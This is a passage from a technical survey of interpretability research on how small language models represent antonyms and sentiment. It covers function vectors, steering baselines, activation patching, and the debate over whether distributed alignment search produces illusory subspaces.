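Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced a method for extracting the representation of a task. They searched among attention heads, because these are the components that move information from the examples to the last token. For antonyms, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on many prompts that list pairs of opposites and end with a new word. Keep the prompts that it answers correctly. For each head, average the vectors it writes at the last token, and call the result ā.
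2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot: slow, tall: cold, early: short, big:". The examples no longer demonstrate any relation. Record the probability of the right answer, *small*.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output at the last token replaced by its ā. The head's effect is the gain in the right answer's probability:

   effect = p(small | shuffled prompt, head set to ā) − p(small | shuffled prompt)

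4. Average this effect over many prompts, do the same for every head, and select the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the averages of the selected heads to get the function vector, v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā_k.
6. Take a new prompt without examples, such as "good:", and add *v* to the residual stream at its last token, in one chosen layer: h′ = h + v.

If the model gives *small* a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt, and inserting one head's average raises this to 0.16, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. In the terms used earlier, step 3 is patching with an average as the source, and step 6 is steering with a strength of 1.

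Todd and colleagues selected heads by their average effect over many tasks, so the same heads support antonyms, translation and past tenses, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. They selected ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, most of them in the early-middle layers. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as *cold* and *slow*.

### Antonyms in GPT-J

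Todd and colleagues began with a cruder vector, the average of the whole residual stream at the last token of antonym prompts. When they added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right opposite for 24.3 percent of new words without any examples in the prompt.

Across six tasks, including antonyms, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, while adding a whole-stream average raised it only to 9.5 percent. On prompts with shuffled examples, the function vector raised accuracy from 39.1 to 90.8 percent. These figures cover only words that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten real examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. Todd and colleagues found similar results when they included the other words.

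They also added the antonym vector to ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". They kept adding it as the model wrote, and counted a success if the right opposite appeared within five tokens. Across five sentence templates, success rates were 0 to 2.7 percent without the vector and 46.0 to 67.7 percent with it. For the template "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J's success rate rose from 2.4 to 52.7 percent. That sentence calls for a synonym, so a vector that only made related words more likely would probably not favour the opposite.

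Adler and colleagues ran a control on GPT-J using vectors built from ten random heads. The model gave the right answer on at most 1 percent of prompts with these vectors, compared with about 85 percent for antonyms with vectors built from selected heads. The random vectors may have been shorter than the selected ones, though, in which case the control isn't fully matched.

### An instruction rather than an answer

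The same function vector has to make the model answer *bad* after "good:" and *small* after "big:", so it can't contain either answer. As noted earlier, adding one fixed vector also can't turn both *hot* into *cold* and *cold* into *hot*. The vector specifies the task of giving an opposite, and the rest of the model computes the word. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it.

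Results across layers support this reading. Function vectors work when added in the early and middle layers, but their effect drops sharply in the late layers. A vector that directly raised the scores of the right tokens would not need many layers after it. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a non-linear computation in the later layers.

The vectors contain some information about likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted them into token scores, they often found the kind of words that the task produces. But a vector rebuilt from this information alone did not reproduce the full effect. Such information would be of little use for antonyms, because the opposites of *hot*, *big* and *late* have little in common beyond being adjectives, unlike the answers in a list of capitals, which are all cities.

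A function vector for antonyms therefore switches on a map from a word to its opposite. It is not an axis of opposition, nor is it a signal that two words are antonyms, since it works when only one word of the pair is in the prompt. The map might lie in the antonym heads that researchers have read from weights, in the MLPs, or in both. One could test this by adding the vector to "good:" while ablating the antonym heads. If the model then failed to answer *bad* but could still give a past tense when given the past-tense vector, the antonym vector would be acting through those heads.

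Adding the vector tests whether the instruction is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, one could take prompts with real examples of opposites, remove the vector's direction from the residual stream at the last token, and see whether the model stops giving opposites. The selected heads serve many tasks, so the directions for antonyms and synonyms may overlap, and the test would need synonym prompts as a control.

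### Different heads can supply the same instruction

Adler and colleagues found a way to select heads with less compute. They estimate what each head would write at a colon in average text, based on how strongly colons usually attend to each type of token and what those tokens usually contribute. They subtract this estimate, called the mean field, from the head's average output at the final colon of the task prompts to get the head's deviation vector. They then select the ten heads with the longest deviation vectors. This takes one run of the model per prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues' method needs a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt.

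The subtraction corrects for heads that output long vectors whatever the task. When Adler and colleagues instead ranked Gemma-2-2B's heads by the length of their average output, the resulting vector for capitals never produced a correct answer.

They compared the two ways of choosing heads, and for each they summed either the heads' average outputs or their deviations. They extracted the vectors from 20 word pairs and tested them on 40 others, using three different splits. The table gives the share of example-free antonym prompts that the model answered correctly. In Gemma-2-2B, they either added the sum of the vectors at a single layer or added each head's vector at that head's own layer.

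| Heads chosen by | Vector made from | Gemma-2-2B, one layer | Gemma-2-2B, separate layers | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | Average output | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Causal effect | Deviation | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Deviation | Average output | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Deviation | Deviation | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

In GPT-J, all four combinations perform equally well, as expected, since seven of the ten heads are the same. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods share only two of ten heads. Those chosen by causal effect are in layers 12 to 15, and those chosen by deviation are mostly in layers 6 to 9. Yet both sets can make the model give opposites about 80 percent of the time. The earlier heads might produce an instruction signal that the later ones pass on, or the model might hold the instruction in several places. Adding the vector from the earlier heads while ablating the later ones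 would help distinguish these explanations.

A successful function vector doesn't identify a unique set of antonym heads or a unique direction. Antonyms may also be unusually easy to trigger, since Gemma-2-2B often gives the right opposite even when the examples are wrong. The choice of heads was decisive for capitals, where a single-layer sum reached 0.91 with heads chosen by causal effect but only 0.01 with heads chosen by deviation.

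### Failures in other models

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors in models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried them on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They also tested task vectors, which replace the whole residual stream at one position instead of adding to it. Both methods can be written as

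h′ = αh + λv

with α equal to 1 for function vectors and 0 for task vectors, and λ usually equal to 1.

The results varied widely between models. Da Silva and colleagues report that steering brought no improvement in many models and sometimes made them worse. They tried every layer and varied the number of heads and the strength of the function vector, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain most of the failures. They conclude that these methods rest on flawed assumptions about what different models have in common, such as that a handful of heads mediates many tasks.

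Only one of the study's 11 tasks is antonyms, and eight are translations to or from English, so an average over the tasks mostly measures translation. The smallest model is also about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small. Still, if function vectors fail even in some models large enough to learn the tasks well, a failed antonym vector in GPT-2 wouldn't show that GPT-2 has no representation of the instruction. The method might have selected the wrong heads, or the instruction might be spread over too many of them.

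### Smaller models and induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models closer to GPT-2's scale, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small and seven Pythia models. They asked whether in-context learning depends on function-vector heads, which they identified with Todd and colleagues' procedure, or on induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it.

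If the examples contain "hot: cold" and the prompt ends with "hot:", an induction head can produce the right answer by copying *cold*, without any information about what the words mean. Antonym prompts must therefore end with a word that isn't among the examples. Even then, an induction head could help with the format, for instance by predicting that a word follows each colon.

Yin and Steinhardt gave each head an induction score and a function-vector score, then compared the top 2 percent on each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. But the top heads of each kind typically scored higher on the other measure than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Ablating one kind could therefore remove part of the other's effect, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. They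 used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy.

In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap narrowed in smaller models, and at 70 million parameters ablating either kind of head had a similar effect. Function-vector scores in Pythia-70M were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for function-vector heads to emerge.

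In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, whereas function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. If so, a small model might remain more dependent on induction.

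Function-vector scores did not rise steadily with the number of parameters, however, and were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B. Each attention head works with 256 numbers in Pythia-1B and 128 in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 64 in GPT-2 small. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that wide heads may favour strong function vectors.

The evidence is also coarser in small models. The top 2 percent of heads is about three heads in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-70M, so the overlap between the two groups can take only a few values. The main results are averages over tasks, so they are stronger evidence that GPT-2 small has function-vector heads in general than that it has a usable antonym vector.

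### What GPT-2 small's vectors contain

Yin and Steinhardt also added function vectors to prompts with shuffled examples. Averaged over 40 tasks, this restored most of the accuracy the models had with real examples, except in Pythia-2.8B. When Adler and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on capitals and past tenses without any examples, the vectors usually failed to produce the right answer.

The difference in prompts probably explains much of the contrast. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer required, so the vector needs to add less information. GPT-J shows a similar pattern, with 90.8 percent accuracy on shuffled prompts but only 57.5 percent without examples.

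In Adler and colleagues' tests, the capitals vector made from deviations led GPT-2 to name a capital city on all 120 test prompts, but it named the right one only once. The vector therefore specifies a category of answer but doesn't make the model find the capital of the country in the prompt. The past-tense vector gave the right answer 22 percent of the time, perhaps because many past tenses need only a small change to the verb.

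A vector of this kind would be nearly useless for antonyms, because opposites have no category in common and an adjective chosen at random would almost never be right. If GPT-2 small can transmit a category but not a relation, antonyms should be among the hardest tasks for its function vectors, even if the model can produce some opposites when given examples.

Adler and colleagues also examined individual heads while GPT-2 processed real examples. They took each head's deviation on each prompt, estimated how it would change the model's final token scores, and recorded where the right answer ranked. In the best head for each task, the right answer's median rank among 50,257 tokens was 5 for capitals and 341 for antonyms. A rank of 341 is still within the top 1 percent of the vocabulary, so the antonym head writes something relevant to the answer. But it could be a category head, which would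 promote *warm* as well as *cold*.

### Heads that help with opposites and hinder another task

An attention head can also make the right answer less likely. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

 

Wang used prompts with four examples of an artificial rule, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", followed by two digits for which the model had to supply the letter. In what Wang calls hierarchical tasks, the letter depends on a comparison, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7. In modular tasks, it depends on whether their sum is divisible by a certain number. Wang selected heads whose output depended on the letters in the examples, then classified them as writers if they favoured the right letter or cancellers if they favoured the wrong one.

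On the hierarchical task, Pythia-410M was right 54.6 percent of the time. Ablating its six canceller heads raised this to 61.4 percent, and ablating its eight writer heads lowered it to 49.4 percent. With only two possible letters, guessing would score 50 percent, so the model could hardly do the task even before any heads were ablated.

Wang then ablated the same groups on antonym prompts with four examples. Removing the six hierarchical cancellers lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, so these heads helped the model with antonyms even though they hindered it on the rule task. Removing just one of the six, head 4 in layer 11, lowered the logit by only 0.069, although that head is the strongest canceller on both kinds of rule.

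Removing the modular task's three cancellers in this model had no clear effect on antonyms (+0.03). All three are also among the six hierarchical cancellers, so the drop of 1.56 must depend on the other three: head 8 in layer 10, head 1 in layer 13 and head 15 in layer 19. These could act alone or in combination with the shared heads, for example if either set can compensate for the loss of the other.

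Wang measured only the right answer's logit, so the drop of 1.56 doesn't show how much the model's predictions changed. It would reduce the odds of the right answer almost fivefold if no other logit changed, but would leave the predictions unchanged if every logit fell by the same amount. Wang also set the heads' outputs to zero and reports no comparison with six random heads. Mean-ablating the three remaining cancellers and recording the logit of *cold* minus that of *warm* after "hot:" would better indicate whether they contribute to opposites in particular.

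## Evidence from patching and steering one good–bad direction

An antonym function vector specifies an operation, turning a word into its opposite, so it doesn't show whether a model places opposite words at two ends of an axis. The best-studied axis of this kind in models of GPT-2's size runs from good to bad. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for it in GPT-2 small, several Pythia models and a few others in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. Later studies of sentiment in language models still build on this work.

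### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues used short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should continue with a word like *great*. If the review says *horrible* and *hated* instead, it should continue with a word like *terrible*. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective for a few dozen adjectives and derived a direction from these vectors in five ways:

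- Mean difference: subtract the average negative vector from the average positive one.
- K-means: let an algorithm sort the vectors into two groups without seeing the labels, and take the line between the groups' centres.
- PCA: take the direction along which the vectors vary most.
- Logistic regression: take the weights of a linear probe.
- DAS: adjust a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

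In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, while none had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. The mean difference and probe directions were the most similar, at 0.99, although these two methods can give quite different directions. The K-means and DAS directions were the least similar, at 0.73, or an angle of 43 degrees.

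Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five methods approximate the same direction with some noise. Their agreement is a little weaker as evidence because every method used the same adjectives and would pick up the same quirks in them. The agreement also varies between models. In StableLM-3B, the similarity between k-means and DAS was only 0.30.

Tests on other words are therefore more convincing. In layers 1 to 9 of GPT-2 small, the k-means groups found from adjectives correctly classified all the held-out adjectives and all the verbs, such as *loved* and *despised*. Accuracy was lower on adverbs in a different template, at 50 percent in the embedding layer, the same as guessing, and at most 84 percent, in layer 6.

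The direction also picked out emotional words in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the sentiment of tokens in the most extreme 0.1 percent of scores at either end. GPT-4's labels matched the direction for 81 to 91 percent of these tokens, depending on the method. Neutral words fell in the middle of the range.

### Patching and ablating along it

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model uses the direction by patching activations along it between positive and negative reviews. They then compared the logits of positive and negative next words.

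The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4B at each method's best layer. A shift of 100 percent means the logit difference changed sign but kept its size. The second test used phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews, followed by the prompt "Review Sentiment:".

| Direction | Template reviews: shift | Template reviews: answers flipped | Treebank: shift | Treebank: answers flipped |
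|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The template reviews contained adjectives that the methods had not used to find the directions, and the methods had not used any verbs. So the model must treat *enjoyed* and *hated* much as it treats *incredible* and *horrible*. The Treebank results are weaker, but the task is also harder for patching because each positive phrase was paired with an unrelated negative phrase of the same length. Patching could therefore give the sentiment of *dreadful* to a word like *the*.

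DAS had the largest effect, but it was the only method trained to produce one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that the published code patches every position in a layer. Copying the whole activation at every position would turn one run into the other and score exactly 100 percent, so a score of 109.8 percent means that patching one direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Their re-run gave 114.7 percent, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4, so the excess over 100 percent may not be real. Either way, DAS's lead over the other methods doesn't show that it found a more accurate sentiment direction. K-means and logistic regression found their directions without using the model's output, so their scores of around 70 percent are a more cautious estimate of the direction's effect.

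The random control adds little here because a random direction contains almost none of the difference between two reviews. Tigges and colleagues made a better comparison in GPT-2 small. They identified nine attention heads that contribute to the film review task and patched the input these heads received from the adjective and verb. Patching all of this input lowered the logit difference by 75 percent and flipped 97 percent of the answers. Patching only the sentiment direction, one dimension out of 768, lowered the difference by 54.8 percent and flipped 58.3 percent of the answers. This direction therefore produced almost three-quarters of the heads' effect on the logit difference.

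Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the direction is necessary. They took Treebank reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and mean-ablated the DAS direction at every token and layer. The logit difference fell by 71 percent and accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Ablating random directions changed both figures by less than 1 percent. On longer IMDB film reviews, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 100 to 57 percent, but they report no random control for that test.

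These ablations include the last token, where the model forms its answer. If the sentiment direction overlaps with the difference between the output words *Positive* and *Negative*, some of the damage could come from deleting the answer after the model has already worked it out from the review. Ablating the direction only at earlier tokens avoids this problem.

### Where in the sentence the sentiment is

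Tigges and colleagues ran such a test on commas, which have no sentiment of their own. Ablating the direction only at the commas in the Treebank reviews lowered Pythia-2.8B's accuracy from 100 to 82 percent. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it to 81 percent. The direction therefore carried nearly all the information from the commas that the model used for this task.

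The model therefore partly summarises the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. A second experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues changed the information that attention heads could read from certain tokens, without changing where the heads attended. Changing the phrases before the commas lowered the logit difference by 38 percent, and changing only the commas and full stops lowered it by 37 percent.

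Punctuation mattered more when the relevant phrase was further away. With no extra text in between, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

In the film reviews, GPT-2 small similarly gathers sentiment information at a noun, the second *movie*, in "This movie is". Heads 1 and 5 in layer 7 read the adjective and verb and write the information there. Later heads read it from that position, although some also read the adjective and verb directly. A search for a temperature axis should therefore cover later tokens as well as *hot* and *cold*, since part of the information in "The soup was hot, so" could be at the comma.

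### One axis for many pairs, but no opposites

These results are the best evidence so far that a small language model uses an axis of opposite meanings. The axis applies to many word pairs and has a neutral middle, and changing a word's position on it changes the model's next-word predictions.

However, the film review task only requires the model to carry sentiment forward, as when it reads *incredible* and predicts *great*. It never has to produce an opposite. The direction also does not identify antonyms, since *perfect* and *ugly* are far apart on it but are not opposites of each other. A model could use this direction without having a map from words to their opposites or any signal that two words are opposites.

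A prompt such as "The opposite of good is" could test whether the model uses the sentiment direction to find opposites. It would be doing so if replacing *good*'s value along that direction with *bad*'s changed the answer from *bad* to *good*. Head 1 in layer 10 would be a natural place to start, because it is one of the heads that read sentiment directly in GPT-2 small and its features included *up* and *down*, and *hard* and *soft*.

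The results also don't show where *hot* and *cold* fall on this good–bad axis, because Tigges and colleagues chose words for their sentiment and didn't test temperature. The two words may differ slightly along it, since many antonym pairs have a good–bad component. Testing for a separate temperature axis would require its own patching experiment.

It is also debatable whether sentiment is one axis or two directions, one for positive and one for negative words. Tigges and colleagues argue that the distinction isn't well defined. They found a direction *x* for whether a word is emotional at all, in addition to the sentiment direction *y*. One can then write

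positive = x + y  and  negative = x − y

and recover *x* and *y* from the sum and difference of the two. The dot product of the positive and negative directions is the squared length of *x* minus the squared length of *y*. If *x* and *y* are equally long, the two directions are at right angles, even though the words differ only along a single axis. This could explain why sparse autoencoder features for happiness and sadness in Gemma did not point in opposite directions.

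### What later work has added

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) patched activations in GPT-2 small one layer at a time. Replacing the activation at a positive word with the activation from a negative word had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, and Hatua concludes that these layers detect the sentiment of individual words. But if two sentences differ in only one word, patching that word at the start of the model is the same as changing it in the prompt. Patching it later has less effect because attention heads have already copied its information elsewhere. We would therefore expect the effect to peak in the early layers even if they did nothing specific to sentiment. Hatua also measured the effect with a probe on the final layer rather than with the model's next-word predictions.

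In GPT-2 small and three Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues' single direction worked best on Treebank phrases when they patched it near the middle of the model. This suggests that the direction is more than a property of the input vectors.

Others have questioned whether one direction is enough. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a shared sentiment direction from smaller subspaces that depend on how a word is used. Tigges and colleagues had also suspected that their direction might split into more specific ones. When they let DAS use more dimensions, the shift on the template reviews hardly changed, while the shift on the Treebank fell from 47.0 percent with one dimension to 42.8 percent with two and 35.9 percent with three. The extra dimensions seem to have fitted details of the templates. This supports a single shared axis but doesn't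 rule out further directions that matter only in certain contexts.

### A fair baseline for steering

Steering needs a stricter baseline than patching, because a large enough vector can change the output whatever it means.

Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 small as it continued an enthusiastic prompt ending "I thought the movie was just very". As they added larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction in the first layer, down to −20, the continuations became more negative and stayed reasonably coherent. In their plots, ordinary tokens in that layer mostly score between about −4 and 2, so if both experiments used a direction of length 1, the strongest steering went far beyond the normal range. They acknowledge this risk. They used only one prompt and report no comparison with a random direction.

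Other studies include such a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which changes the language a model writes in, compares its steering vector with random vectors of the same length. But matching the length isn't enough. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added vectors to GPT-2 small's residual stream before layer 6 on about two million tokens of web text. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. They compared three kinds of direction:

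- **Uniformly random:** every direction in the 768-dimensional space is equally likely.
- **Towards another activation:** the direction is x₁ − h, where *h* is the current activation and x₁ is another one.
- **Between two other activations:** the direction is x₁ − x₂, where neither is the current activation.

Uniformly random directions had the smallest effect. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random vector mostly points where they vary little. Almost any meaningful direction would therefore have a larger effect than this control, even one unrelated to sentiment. Directions towards another activation had the largest effect, but they subtract the current activation h, which partly erases information about the current token. Lee and Heimersheim therefore recommend directions between two other activations.

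Differences between two artificial activations, generated with the same averages and correlations as real ones, had nearly the same effect as differences between two real activations. So most of the advantage over uniformly random directions came from these overall statistics rather than from anything a particular activation represented.

The recommended baseline suits sentiment well because the good–bad direction is also a difference between activations. One could split the same adjectives into two random groups, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and scale the result to the length of the sentiment vector. If steering with the sentiment vector moved the logits of *good* and *bad* apart much more than steering with the baseline vector, the effect would depend on which words were in each group.

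KL divergence alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because it measures any change in the output. A vector that made GPT-2 produce nonsense would score highly. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses a more specific measure for sentiment in GPT-2 small. It takes the average log-probability of eight positive words, such as *good* and *lovely*, and subtracts that of eight negative words. The score is the change in this difference under steering, divided by the gap between real positive and negative prompts. A score of 1 means that steering made a negative prompt's predictions as positive as a real positive prompt's, and a score far above 1 would suggest that the steering was too strong.

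Steering tests also have to vary the strength, because two directions that look equally weak at one strength could look very different at another. Lee and Heimersheim found that many vectors had little effect until they passed a certain length, after which the effect grew steadily.

### When a single direction fails

Even a well-controlled steering vector may work on average but fail on many individual prompts. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which has about 7 billion parameters. Each of the 36 data sets covered one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars next week. For each behaviour, Braun averaged the differences in activations between the opposite answers in 250 pairs, then added the result at layer 13 while the model answered 500 other questions. Some behaviours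 were easy to steer, but for others the vector often had little effect or pushed the answer the wrong way.

The average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector was one of two measurements that predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. When the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and failed less often.

This predicts trouble for any attempt to steer with a single antonym vector. In the earlier example of *hot*–*cold*, *tall*–*short* and *rich*–*poor*, each pair differed along its own axis. With *n* such pairs, the cosine similarity between each difference and their average is

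1/√n

The average of three orthogonal antonym directions of equal length has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of them. For 100 directions, the similarity is 0.1, so the average barely points along any of them. Sentiment avoids this problem because its pairs share an axis and everyone agrees which end is positive.

Braun's other predictor was how well the two kinds of answer were separated along the steering direction:

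d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

Here *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average positions of the two groups, and *v*₊ and *v*₋ are their variances. If both groups are normally distributed with the same variance, a d′ of 4 leaves about 2 percent of the examples on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a d′ of 1 leaves about 31 percent. At a d′ of 1, the direction doesn't reliably separate the two behaviours, and moving every activation by the same amount along it is unlikely to have the same effect on each.

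The evidence for both predictors is a correlation across behaviours in one chat model, so it doesn't prove what causes steering to fail. But both can be calculated from the activations alone, before any steering. Calculating them for GPT-2 small would show whether temperature, size or speed has an axis as consistent as the one for sentiment.

Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. For a given behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. The same direction can also have opposite effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that made a model more likely to answer yes to simple factual questions. On questions about chakras, steering along it moved the answers one way with no earlier conversation and the other way after a full one. A good–bad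 direction found in one-line film reviews could likewise have a different effect in a long text, even if it passes every test on short ones.

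## Evidence from learned subspaces, and how subspace patching can mislead

A direction taken from an average or a probe may not affect the model's output, and a researcher can find out only by intervening on it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead starts from the desired change in the output and searches for a subspace whose replacement produces that change. DAS had a larger effect than any other method in the sentiment experiments, so it is an obvious way to look for an antonym subspace. But a search over every direction in a layer can also find a subspace whose replacement changes the output for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

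### How distributed alignment search works

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023. Each training example consists of a base prompt, a source prompt and the answer that the model should give after the patch. The base could be "A word similar to hot is", the source "The opposite of hot is", and the desired answer *cold*. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, *k*. The intervention is ordinary subspace patching, except that *U*, the matrix whose *k* columns span the subspace, is unknown at first. Training starts from a random *U*, runs the remaining layers on the patched activation and computes

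loss = −log p(*cold*)

which is small when the model gives *cold* a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts *U* to lower the average loss over many examples, while the model's own weights stay fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that testing candidate mappings between concepts and activations one by one is expensive, which is the problem that gradient descent addresses.

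The training set can also include pairs for which replacing the information about the relation should not change the answer, such as pairs where the base and source prompts both require an opposite. Including them makes training less likely to find a subspace that pushes the model towards opposites regardless of the source prompt.

Even one direction in GPT-2 small has 768 adjustable numbers, and the training set may contain only a few hundred pairs, so DAS can fit accidental details of the prompts. The result therefore has to be tested on prompts not used in training. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patched prompts on which the model gives the desired answer.

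### How a patch can work through the wrong direction

Held-out prompts don't remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change the output as intended even if the model never uses that subspace for the task.

Suppose a component produces two numbers at the last token. The first is 1 on prompts for an opposite and −1 on prompts for a similar word, but it has no effect on later parts of the model. The second is 0 on every prompt, but raising it would make the model more likely to output the opposite. The component therefore produces (1, 0) on "opposite" prompts and (−1, 0) on "similar" prompts. The model normally gets the instruction through a route outside this component.

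Now patch from the first prompt into the second along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have positions 1/√2 and −1/√2 along *v*, a difference of √2, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it never takes on real prompts, and the model's output moves towards the opposite. The patch used the difference in the first number between the prompts to change the second number, which affects the output. Neither number carries the instruction to the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

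DAS would favour exactly this combination. Patching along a direction (cos θ, sin θ) changes the second number by

2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ

The change is zero along either coordinate alone and greatest at 45 degrees, which is *v*.

Replacing both numbers instead makes the activation (1, 0). The second number stays at 0, so the output doesn't change. Part of the component therefore appears to matter even though replacing the whole component has no effect.

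Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake either. Removing *v* from the "opposite" activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the negative second number pushes the model away from the opposite. A researcher who relied on these two tests would conclude that the direction was sufficient and necessary.

### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the name-completion task, where GPT-2 small should answer *Mary* because the sentence has already repeated *John*. Earlier work had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name, so a patch that reverses it should make the model answer *John*.

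They used DAS to search for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8, which everything written so far at that position has to pass through, and in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, so the hidden activations have many disconnected directions.

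The table shows how much each patch lowered the correct name's logit relative to the other name's. Here 100 percent means the preference disappeared, whereas in the sentiment experiments it meant the preference reversed.

| What was replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
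| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, limited to what the main later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing the activation along only one direction reduced that preference by almost half. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of that reduction. The worked example shows the same pattern.

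The residual stream direction passed the same check. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction that Makelov and colleagues found without DAS, by calculating which change would most shift the later heads' attention between the two names. Two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Patching the residual stream direction had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, so exceeding the full patch is not enough to show that a direction is spurious. It is much more suspicious if a direction has a large effect when the full patch has almost none.

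The test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts, so the MLP result did not come from overfitting to particular words. It also did not depend on what the MLP had learned, since Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal passing between them and can write to the part of the residual stream that the later component reads, even if it normally doesn't.

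If GPT-2 small has heads that carry the instruction to give an opposite from one layer to another, DAS could find an "antonym direction" in each MLP between those heads, even if none of these MLPs helps produce antonyms.

### The reply from DAS's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part, even if it describes the computation correctly.

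Wu and colleagues' counterexample uses a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input *x* into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is *x*. The third number carries *x* to the output, so patching it from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then remove the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that cannot affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives only 1.8, so a direction that everyone accepts as genuine seems to fail the test.

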